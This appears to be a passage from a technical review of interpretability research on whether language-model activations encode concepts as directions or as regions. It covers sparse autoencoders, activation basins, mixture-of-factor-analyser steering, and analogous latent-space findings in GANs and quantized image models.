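| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
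| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |

Differences between randomly paired prompts are the strictest control, because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. Contrastive directions also gave values of about 2.3 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B show that Janiak and colleagues' exception does not hold for every Gemma model and every way of moving an activation.

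The control results make the effect convincing, but it is small. With an exponent of *p* = 2.3, an activation has to move only about 5% further along an even mixture than along a single direction, compared with a possible maximum of 41%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of *p* is higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the directions the model uses. When they gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily to about 2.

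They also tested a small artificial network with known features. The exact feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. Contrastive directions in language models could be misaligned to a similar degree, but the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so its exponents may not carry over to language models. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature, because a search for high-exponent directions in preliminary experiments found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

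### Barriers between natural activations

These exponents describe how far a plateau extends but not what lies beyond it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explored this by moving activations around circles centred on the origin, so every activation on a path had the same length. They ran these activations through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved for each small step around the circle, which they call speed.

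The layers pack neighbouring points closely together where speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. A low-speed stretch is called a basin, and a peak in speed between two basins is called a barrier. Basins and barriers correspond to the plateaus and edges in the earlier studies.

Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations, from real text, with two kinds of synthetic ones. They drew Gaussian activations at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and made shuffled activations by taking each coordinate from a different natural activation. On a circle through two natural activations, a barrier typically separated them, while two synthetic activations generally shared one basin.

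Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The AUROC is the chance that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The speeds around natural and synthetic activations differed noticeably only over several layers, not in a single layer, as the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large would suggest.

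Gaussian activations vary as much as natural ones along every direction, so the amount of variation cannot explain the difference. But they could still be unrealistic on the direction view, which says a real activation should be a sum of only a few concept directions. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built such sums by taking a real activation and replacing each of its active sparse-autoencoder directions with another that is active about as often, keeping the same strengths.

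The plateaus around these sums were less pronounced than those around real activations. Choosing replacements that also preserved the angles to the strongest direction reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. The autoencoder's errors contributed little. A plateau therefore seems to depend on which directions occur together, not only on their number and strength.

Finlayson and colleagues also found signs that the layers correct synthetic activations. Natural activations usually lengthen as they pass through the layers, while many synthetic ones shorten at first. After more layers, the synthetic activations grew at rates closer to those of natural ones, which suggests that they had moved towards the regions where natural activations lie.

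### Steering into another basin

If different basins lead to different kinds of output, steering should work when it moves an activation into the right basin and fail when it stops short or goes too far. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They averaged the layer-16 activations for Wikipedia articles in each language and used the difference between the averages as the steering direction.

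Moving an activation around a circle along this direction revealed two basins. The model's most likely next token was usually English in one and Chinese in the other. When the team added a direction from English to Greek, the resulting surface had a basin for each of the three languages, and the English basin was the largest.

The new method chooses a separate strength for each activation, so that the activation lands at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. If an activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin, the method leaves it unchanged. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it belonged to another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

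| Steering strength | Chinese: Wikipedia | Chinese: other web text | Not Chinese: Wikipedia | Not Chinese: other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each activation | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

On Wikipedia text, which was used to tune the fixed strength, choosing the strength from the basins instead reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens by about 6% and increased the share of Chinese tokens by about 1.5%. The changes were larger on other web text, at 19% and 4%.

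Adjusting the strength for each activation might help even without basins, because the linear model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also implies that the best strength varies between inputs. But the new method set its strengths from the speed alone, without using the tokens the model would produce, so its success is evidence that the basins match real differences in output. The method also needs both the region and the direction, since a direction leads to the Chinese basin and the basin's position determines how far to go.

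### Are plateaus regions shaped by directions?

Regions and directions would be compatible if the feature directions determined the shape of each plateau. In the extreme case of an infinite exponent, every direction would have its own threshold, and the plateau would be a box like one of the cells in the cube example. An activation could move freely inside the box until it reached a wall.

The exponents support a weak version of this idea. Feature directions reach the edge sooner than their mixtures, but at an exponent of 2.3 the plateau is much closer to a ball than to a box. Each measurement covers only two directions and uses the median response over 30 prompts, so it does not show that the same directions shape every individual plateau.

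The results of Giglemiani and colleagues are harder to explain with directions and their thresholds alone, because sums of suitable directions should then have had normal plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that natural activations lie on a curved surface and later layers move activations that are slightly off it back onto it. The directions leading off such a surface would change from place to place, so no fixed set of directions would describe all the plateau edges.

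A stricter test would use a set of directions and thresholds to predict where the edge lies between two new prompts. None of these studies tried this.

The number of basins is also unknown, but the barrier results give a rough lower limit. In the AUROC calculation, a natural pair in a shared basin has a barrier of zero, so it can at best tie with a synthetic pair. OLMo's score of 0.996 therefore means that at most one of the 128 natural pairs shared a basin. If there were ten equally common basins, about 13 pairs would have shared one. There are probably at least a few dozen basins, and there could be vastly more.

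It is also unclear what a basin represents. The language experiment suggests broad basins that each hold many different activations, but the circles through random pairs suggest that almost every activation has its own basin. Both could be true if basins are nested, or if the number of basins that appear depends on which slice of the space is examined.

Researchers could test whether basins correspond to concepts by using many activations for the same word in slightly different contexts, a case that Finlayson and colleagues leave to future work. If there were barriers between all of these activations, a basin would correspond to a single activation rather than to a concept. If barriers appeared only when the meaning changed, basins would be much stronger candidates for concepts.

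## Do regions or directions describe language-model activations better?

Steering from English to Chinese worked best with both a direction to follow and a region to stop in. Researchers can also fit a direction-based model and a region-based model to the same activations, then check which describes them more simply and gives better control over the output. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding directions, and a comparable tool for regions became available in 2026. The comparison is difficult because each tool can find only the shapes its design allows.

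### What a sparse autoencoder can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these shapes for several SAE designs. In the paper's terms, a unit's receptive field is the set of activations that switch it on. In the most common design, each unit is a ReLU neuron, so its receptive field is a half-space. In the TopK design, only the *k* units with the largest outputs stay on, so each unit's receptive field depends on the other units' outputs. It consists of pyramid-shaped pieces that separate activations mainly by angle.

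A unit can represent exactly one concept only if its receptive field fits that concept. ReLU SAEs therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions, because *k* is the same for every input. Hindupur and colleagues call this match between an SAE's design and the layout of concepts a duality, and tested what happens when the two don't match.

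In one test, they placed clusters of points in a plane, some far from the origin and others closer in, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored units by F1, which is 1 if a unit is on for every point in a cluster and for no others. The best ReLU units scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most about 0.5 on an inner one.

Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE used the same number of active units, *k*, for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. ReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active units to the cluster.

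Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE for data with both properties. Each unit has a prototype, and the unit's score is the negative squared distance from the activation to that prototype, multiplied by a constant. A function called sparsemax then adds the same number to every score and replaces negative results with zero. The number is set so that the outputs sum to 1.

Suppose the prototypes for cold, lukewarm and hot water are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the constant is 1. An input at 0.4 has scores of −0.16, −0.36 and −2.56. Adding 0.76 to each gives 0.6, 0.4 and −1.8, and the −1.8 becomes 0.

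| Input | Cold | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lukewarm unit is on only between 0 and 2, a range with limits on both sides that no single ReLU unit can match.

SpaDE's best units scored 1 on the inner and outer clusters, on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on four of ten image classes in DINOv2, including French horns and petrol pumps. However, these tests suit SpaDE's design, because all the concepts were mutually exclusive and most formed clusters, the layout that a distance-based SAE needs. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting a tool to the data rather than as the best SAE, and they compare their argument to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement. Their argument also weakens SAEs as evidence for the linear representation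 hypothesis, since an SAE returns a dictionary of directions however the concepts are laid out.

### Combining half-spaces

A single unit fails on inner clusters, but several units together can pick out regions that one unit cannot. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and an SAE unit as the set of inputs that switch it on. The unit's set depends on its bias and activation function as well as its direction. The inputs that switch on several ReLU units at once lie in the convex region where the units' half-spaces overlap.

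Zhang and colleagues prove when such an SAE could separate a concept exactly. One unit is enough if the concept's convex hull and the hull of all other inputs are apart. Several units are enough under the weaker condition that no other inputs lie inside the concept's hull or come arbitrarily close to it. Lukewarm water meets only the weaker condition. A ring-shaped concept with another concept in the middle meets neither.

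In an experiment with a cluster surrounded by others, the SAE's best single ReLU unit had an F1 of 0.405, but seven units combined had an F1 of 0.887. The SAE therefore contained much of the information that seemed to be missing from its single units. The gains on real data varied. Using five units raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768 for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but using three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for one-star reviews.

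The sets that SAEs learn also differ from the ones people would choose. In 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective unit that was on for at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. The unit's set roughly matched the letter's in only 5% of cases. The unit for *b* was also on for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a *b* near the start of a token.

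### A mixture of regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, made regions the basic unit instead. They used a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s that describes data as many overlapping clouds, each with its own main directions of variation. For an activation *x* in region *k*, the model is

*x* = *μₖ* + *Wₖz* + *ε*.

The centroid *μₖ* is the centre of the region, which here is a cloud of activations rather than a polytope. The columns of *Wₖ* are the region's own directions, *z* gives how far the activation lies along each of them, and *ε* is noise, independent for each coordinate. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

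An activation can belong to one region even when another region's centroid is closer. Suppose region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and region B at (2, 4). Both stretch vertically, with *W* equal to (0, 3) for A and (0, 1) for B, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The activation (0.2, 4) is much closer to B's centroid. But if the regions are equally common, A is about 93 times as likely, because the activation lies well within A's vertical spread and far outside B's horizontal spread. The model then represents the activation as A's centroid plus an upward offset of about 3.9.

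Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each region with ten directions, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations.

One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centroid promoted words such as "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance". One of the region's directions promoted "fantasy", "tale" and "realms", another "television" and "series", and a third "detective", "espionage" and "spy". A narrower region covers the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. The data determine the space that a region's ten directions span but not the directions themselves, which can be rotated within that space without changing the fit. A single direction therefore need not have a meaning.

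Some concepts extend over several regions. Emotion, for example, covers a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. They criticise SAEs for scattering complex concepts over many directions that researchers must group afterwards, but researchers must also group the regions of a mixture when it spreads a concept over many of them.

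The mixture includes both simple schemes for the cube as special cases. With eight regions and no directions, it would store the eight corners as prototypes. With one region centred on the origin and three directions, it would describe a large red ball as the centre plus one step along each direction. A researcher who chooses thousands of regions with ten directions each fixes a compromise between the two schemes before training starts. The mixture would divide even a featureless cloud of points into as many regions as the researcher asked for, so finding regions is not alone evidence that the network has them. A fairer test would give several mixtures the same total number of centroids and directions, divide that total differently in each, and compare how well they predict new activations.

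Like the clusters of Black and colleagues, a mixture cannot add concepts together, which is its main weakness. To represent a duck on a sunny day, it needs either a separate region or a "sunny" direction inside the duck region. Adding directions works for a few variations per region, but every region needs its own "sunny" direction. This is why a mixture did worse than even an SAE on the summed shapes that Fel and colleagues used to test their block-sparse featurizers.

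### Which description is simpler?

To compare the two descriptions, Shafran and colleagues broke activations into parts and measured the share of the total length that came from parts people could interpret. The average was 0.96 for mixtures with about 8,000 regions and 0.29 for large public SAEs.

The gap exaggerates the difference, partly because of how the study counts parts. It counts a mixture's description as two parts, the centroid and the offset, although specifying the offset takes ten numbers. It counts an SAE's description as one part for each active direction. The mixture's dictionary is also large. With 8,000 regions, it contains 8,000 centroids and 80,000 directions, compared with about 65,000 directions in the SAE for Gemma and 131,000 in the one for Llama.

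SAE directions and mixture offsets were also labelled differently. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each direction's existing description fitted the text, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of graduate students. For a mixture's offset, graduate students judged whether the activations nearest to it within the region shared a concept that was weaker in those farthest away. This tests a whole ten-dimensional neighbourhood, and similar texts are likely to pass. An SAE direction with a clear meaning can still fail if its description is poor.

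Weighting by length may further raise the mixture's score. If a centroid has length 9 and the offset has length 3, the centroid alone gives a score of 0.75. Centroids also include whatever all activations have in common, which may make them longer without adding information specific to the text. The result does support the narrower claim that people can usually recognise what the activations in a region share.

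The text of the paper says that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than mixtures in every setting, but its figures do not all support this. In each model, the largest mixtures had a lower error than the SAE at one of the two layers and a higher error at the other. Using only the nearest centroid from a standard clustering method gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as high as those of a mixture of the same size, so the offsets clearly improve accuracy.

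### Finding the variables a model uses

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their method could locate information that affects a model's answers. In one set of tasks, RAVEL, this information is the continent, country or language of a place. In another, which uses multiple-choice questions, it is a pointer to the position of the correct answer. A method has to isolate the part of the activation that carries the information, and is scored on whether changing that part changes the model's answer as intended.

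The table shows the percentage scores. PCA uses the principal components of the activations. The last two columns show supervised methods. One learns a mask that selects useful components, and the other, DAS, learns the relevant directions. The SAE and the mixture also used labels to select their components.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
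| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for each layer on the benchmark's own training examples, instead of using the large general-purpose ones. The new mixtures had 25 to 250 regions, and the reported results are for the best settings. The SAEs had learned from general text, so part of the mixture's lead may come from training on the same kind of prompt as the test.

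When the offsets were removed in Gemma, leaving only the centroids, the scores for continent (86), language (64) and country (59) barely changed, but the score for the answer's position fell from 80 to 39. An activation's region was therefore enough to control facts about a place, but controlling the answer's position also required the activation's offset within the region.

Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyser, which has one centroid and one set of directions for all activations. It scored as well as the mixture on continent, language and country, so the mixture's lead over the SAE on those tasks cannot come from having many regions. Regions are therefore sufficient for these variables but not necessary, which complicates the apparent split between regions for broad categories and directions for finer variables.

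On the pointer, the single factor analyser scored only 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder variables need local directions. But PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, close to the mixture in one model and above it in the other. The single analyser had no more directions than one region of the mixture, so it may have failed because it had too few rather than because they weren't local.

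### Steering towards a place or along a direction

A mixture allows a different way of steering, which is to move an activation towards a centroid. Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation *x* with (1 − *α*)*x* + *αμ*, where *μ* is the centroid and *α* is between 0 and 1. When *α* is 0.3, the activation moves 30% of the way to the centroid.

They steered continuations of "I think that" towards 250 randomly chosen centroids or along 250 SAE directions at each layer. A language model scored how well the text matched the concept's description and how fluent it was, and they kept each concept's best score over a range of steering strengths. The mixtures' median score was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at an early Llama layer. The mixtures scored higher because their text matched the concept more closely, although it was slightly less fluent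 on average. Using more regions did not consistently help.

Prompting and a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1 still beat both mixtures and SAEs. The prompt named the concept to discuss, so it could get these models to discuss it without anyone having to identify regions or directions in their activations.

The steering test scored each centroid and each SAE direction on its own theme, so the two methods were not tested on the same concepts, and a broad theme such as film genres may be easier to recognise than a narrow one. But a smaller experiment at one Gemma layer supports the idea that centroids represent places. Moving activations towards centroids gave an average score of 0.24, while adding the centroids as if they were directions gave 0.12. SAE directions scored slightly higher when added (0.195) than when activations were moved towards them (0.177).

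Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, applied the same kind of mixture to two vision-language models, which process image patches and words in the same residual stream. Some regions contained both. For example, one region in Qwen3-VL held image patches of polar bears and text about them, and one in LLaVA-1.5 held rockets and launches. In LLaVA, the number of mixed regions rose from 0 at layer 8 to 472 of 8,192 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, the number was 464 at layer 9, then fell to 61 and later rose to 128. The early peak may be because Qwen3-VL feeds visual information into several early layers.

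Steering image patches in an early LLaVA layer towards regions of visual concepts scored 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an SAE designed for such models and 0.09 for directions based on differences between average activations. The comparison with directions is uneven, because Kachko and colleagues derived them from sentences but applied them to images. People who rated 80 outputs also preferred steering towards regions, giving it a median score of 1.64, compared with 1.43 for prompting and about 0.3 for each of the other methods. Steering in late layers was less reliable.

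An activation's position within a region also reflected meaning shared by pictures and words. Kachko and colleagues tried to match photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with images of their written names, using activations from a late layer of Qwen3-VL. They found the right match 14.9% of the time when they compared raw activations, and 48.6% of the time when they compared each activation's region and its coordinates within that region.

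### An outside test

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They drew random points from the shape that each method found, steered a model towards them, and checked the text it produced. Steering towards points from a good shape for "animals" should make the model write about animals every time, and about many different ones. The overall score, out of 2, combines these two requirements with fluency and how well the model still followed its instructions.

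| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region of a mixture | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The mixture beat the SAE in two models and lost in the other two, so its advantage in the original study does not hold generally. Both methods were tested in less than ideal conditions. Appapogu and colleagues used only the region that best matched each concept, although a concept like "animals" may well cover several. They also steered with the SAE by moving activations towards points on its directions. In the experiment on Gemma, this had worked slightly worse than adding the directions.

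The benchmark also tested whether location matters apart from directions. Several methods started from a concept's average activation and added as many as 16 directions, derived, for example, from the differences between the averages for lions, eagles and other animals. When Appapogu and colleagues replaced the average with the origin, leaving only the directions, these methods did worse in all four models.

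In the smallest model, random points around the average did almost as well as the full methods, which Appapogu and colleagues suggest may favour prototypes over directions. The results from the larger models do not fit this interpretation. In Gemma-3-27B, random points around the average scored 0.63, while the same average with directions based on differences between members scored 1.45. In Llama, the scores were 0.32 and 1.22. Most points around an average are unlike any real activation, and the directions limit the samples to the ways one animal or country differs from another.

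## What image generators show about regions and dimensions

The designers of many image generators choose the shape of the latent space before training, and training determines only which part of it produces which picture. Nobody chooses where a language model's activations will lie, so researchers have to fit shapes to them afterwards.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones. The random numbers usually come from a standard normal distribution, so the codes form one round cloud with no gaps and no special directions. Real images are less evenly spread. For example, there are many different photographs of frogs and of lorries, but none of anything halfway between the two.

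### Why borders produce bad images

A generator is a continuous function, so any path from a code for a frog to a code for a lorry must pass through codes that produce images of neither. Suppose the two classes of image are a distance *G* apart, and the image changes by at most *L* for each unit the code moves. A strip of codes at least *G*/*L* wide then separates the two classes, and every code in it produces a bad image. A steeper generator, with a larger *L*, can have a thinner strip, but no continuous generator can eliminate it.

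The share of codes in the strips depends on the layout. For example, a generator might have a single latent variable, two equally common classes and strips 0.1 wide. If negative codes produce frogs and positive codes produce lorries, the strip at zero contains about 4.0% of the codes. If the middle half of the distribution produces frogs and both ends produce lorries, the two strips together contain about 6.4%. A good generator therefore has small borders, especially where codes are common.

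Normalizing flows, which are generators that can also run backwards from an image to its code, have the same problem as GANs. In *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space*, Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023) prove that a flow's steepest slope must grow without limit as its output approaches a distribution made of separate pieces.

### The best partition

Milman and Neeman (2018), in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture*, worked out which partition of a normal distribution has the smallest border, weighting each stretch of border by how common the codes there are. For *m* cells in *d* dimensions, with *m* at most *d* + 1, the best cells are the Voronoi cells of *m* equidistant points. If the cells are equally large, each contains the codes closest to one of the points. *m* is limited because a plane can hold only three equidistant points and three-dimensional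 space only four.

Three equal classes in a plane occupy three 120-degree wedges, as cats, dogs and horses do under neural collapse. If the borders are strips 0.1 wide, about 6.0% of codes fall within them, whereas about 7.3% would with two parallel borders.

The cells for equal classes are cones with their tips at the origin. As with the corners of the cube, the point *p* nearest to a code *x* is the one with the largest value of *x·p*. Doubling *x* doubles all these values, so their order stays the same. A code's class therefore depends only on its direction from the origin, and each class is a convex region made up of a range of directions.

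In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) applied this theorem to generators. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. They proved that this partition gives a precision arbitrarily close to the best possible if the generator can be steep enough. The proof assumes that the classes are separate and equally common, and that the midpoint between any two classes is closer to those two than to any third. It does not show that other layouts must be worse.

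### Tests on trained GANs

Training may not find the best layout, so Issenhuth and colleagues tested what GANs had learned. They generated images from random codes, labelled the images with a separate classifier, and trained a linear classifier to predict each label from the code alone. They also measured convexity by taking two codes of the same class and checking whether the codes on the line between them also produced that class. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

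| Images | Latent dimensions | Precision | Linear accuracy | Convexity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 93.2% | 90.4% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional GAN | 64 | 66.8% | 65.3% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer GAN | 256 | 72.8% | 70.7% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional GAN | 64 | 64.3% | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer GAN | 64 | 64.2% | 26.5% | 39.2% |

The MNIST results are close to what the theorem predicts. The theorem does not cover the CIFAR-100 models, because 64 dimensions cannot hold 100 equidistant points. Some of the shortfall on photographs may also come from the classifier's mistakes, since it correctly labelled only 80.2% of real CIFAR-10 test images and 61.8% of CIFAR-100 test images.

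When the team varied the width of the generator, the correlation between precision and linear accuracy was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. But wider generators are better in many ways, so the correlation does not show that the layout caused the precision. The relationship also does not hold between datasets. The convolutional GAN for CIFAR-100 was almost as precise as the one for CIFAR-10 but had less than half the linear accuracy.

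An intervention gives better evidence of cause. Issenhuth and colleagues trained GANs using only codes away from the borders of the ideal partition. At first, they also rewarded the generator for giving each cell its own kind of image. On CIFAR-10, precision rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while recall, the share of real images that the generator can approximate, fell from 62.6% to 59.2%. A rival method that drew its codes from separate clusters, without the equal angles, reached a precision of 74.6%, so most of the gain may come from the gaps between groups of codes rather than from the equal angles.

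Neither measure tests whether a code's length matters. In 64 dimensions, almost all random codes have a length close to 8, so a generator has little chance to use length even if it would help. A more direct test of the cones would be to lengthen or shorten codes and check whether the class changes.

The layout also depends on how the classes relate to one another. When Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN on three groups of points that lay almost in a line, it divided the latent space with two parallel borders, with the middle group between them. A rough calculation suggests that this layout leaves fewer codes in the borders than three wedges would, about 7.3% instead of 8.0%. Wedges would need a border between the outer groups, which must be twice as wide because those groups are twice as far apart as neighbours are. One direction with two thresholds is enough to separate the three groups,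 as it would be for cold, lukewarm and hot water.

### Editing faces along directions

Many attributes of faces vary continuously. Young and old faces have middle-aged ones between them, so a generator can move from young to old without producing a bad image. This suggests that categories divide the latent space into regions, while graded attributes vary continuously across it.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) provide a partial test in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces with a GAN whose codes each have 512 numbers, and used a separate network to score each face for five attributes. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and found a flat boundary that separated the codes of the two groups. They then used the direction at right angles to the boundary to edit faces.

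| Faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All others | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The table shows how often the boundary put a face on the correct side. Moving a code along the pose direction turned the head smoothly, although the researchers had found that direction using only two labels, left and right. The head even turned to profile views that were rare in the training photographs. We would not expect this if the network stored left and right as separate regions, so pose fits the suggestion well.

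The accuracies do not separate graded attributes from categories. Age and pose are both graded, but on the full set age had the lowest score and pose had the highest. Glasses, which a face either has or lacks, came in between. Shen and colleagues also did not measure whether glasses appear suddenly as a code crosses the boundary, as the suggestion predicts.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, contains a hint of such a threshold. Pushing codes towards "glasses" made the faces look much older, but pushing them towards "old" barely changed the scores for glasses. If few faces are close to the boundary for glasses, a moderate push towards old age would carry few of them across it. Differences in how the scores scale could also produce this asymmetry.

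These directions overlap because attributes go together in the training photographs, where older people wear glasses more often. To change one attribute without another, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap. If the direction for age is (1, 0) and the direction for gender is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, and the corrected age direction is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with the gender direction is zero. StyleGAN, a later generator, first converts each code to a second latent space whose shape it learns, and there the directions are nearly at right angles without any correction. (Its style channels even give some attributes their own axis.)

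Edits along a direction stop working beyond some distance from the boundary. Past about five units, the edited face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a given boundary, so the generator had almost no training there. The direction keeps its meaning only up to a limit, but that limit need not be the edge of a region for any concept.

Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 faces with visible defects and found a direction that repaired some of them. If bad images came only from thin strips between classes, a single direction would rarely lead out of every strip. Faces vary fairly continuously, so their defects probably have other causes too.

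A stronger test of the suggestion would use one generator with both kinds of attribute. For example, researchers could find the direction that makes a 3 thicker in a GAN for digits, then check whether it also thickens a 7 and whether moving along it leaves the digit's class unchanged.

### Learned points or a fixed grid

Designers can also impose regions or axes directly by allowing only a limited set of codes. The encoder of a vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE) turns an image into a grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest code in a codebook of *K* learned points, and a decoder reconstructs the image from these codes. Like a store of prototypes, the codebook divides the space into Voronoi cells. A second network can learn to generate new images by choosing codes from the codebook.

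*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, FSQ, that reduces each vector to a few numbers, limits their range and rounds each one separately. It has no learned points. On an axis with five levels, for example, FSQ can compute 2 tanh(*z*) and round to the nearest whole number, so 0.4 becomes 0.76 and then 1, while −1.5 becomes −1.81 and then −2. Four axes with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes, whose cells are boxes aligned with the axes.

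Mentzer and colleagues trained the same kind of generator on ImageNet with FSQ and with vector quantization, and the two methods produced almost equally good images. They compared the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. FSQ with 1,000 codes scored 4.534 and used all of them, while vector quantization with 1,024 codes scored 4.509 and used 81%. FSQ was slightly worse on depth estimation, image segmentation and colouring black-and-white photographs.

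The learned points became harder to train as codebooks grew. In a smaller experiment, vector quantization reconstructed images best with about 2,000 codes, and beyond that it left more than half of its codes unused. FSQ kept improving with more codes. Later methods have dealt with much of this problem, including the one in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025).

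Using every code does not guarantee a good fit. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 methods the same activations from an existing encoder, then retrained the decoder for each method. Each method represented an image with 512 codes, chosen from 65,536 possible codes. The methods included product quantization, which splits each vector into parts and gives each part its own small codebook, and binary spherical quantization (BSQ), which keeps only the sign of each coordinate of a vector on a sphere.

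| Method | Squared error | Codes used | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector quantization | 0.422 | 0.2% | 5.05 |
| Best recent vector quantization | 0.201 | 99.9% | 0.86 |
| Best product quantization | 0.209 | 100% | 0.93 |
| BSQ | 0.231 | 100% | 1.07 |
| FSQ | 0.272 | 100% | 1.23 |

With ideal training, free points do at least as well as a grid, because they can be arranged as one. They can do much better when the activations fill only part of the space. Suppose all activations lie on the diagonal of a square. Sixteen free points can all be spread along it, but a four-by-four grid has only four points there. The grid's gaps along the diagonal are four times as wide, so its average squared error is 16 times as large.

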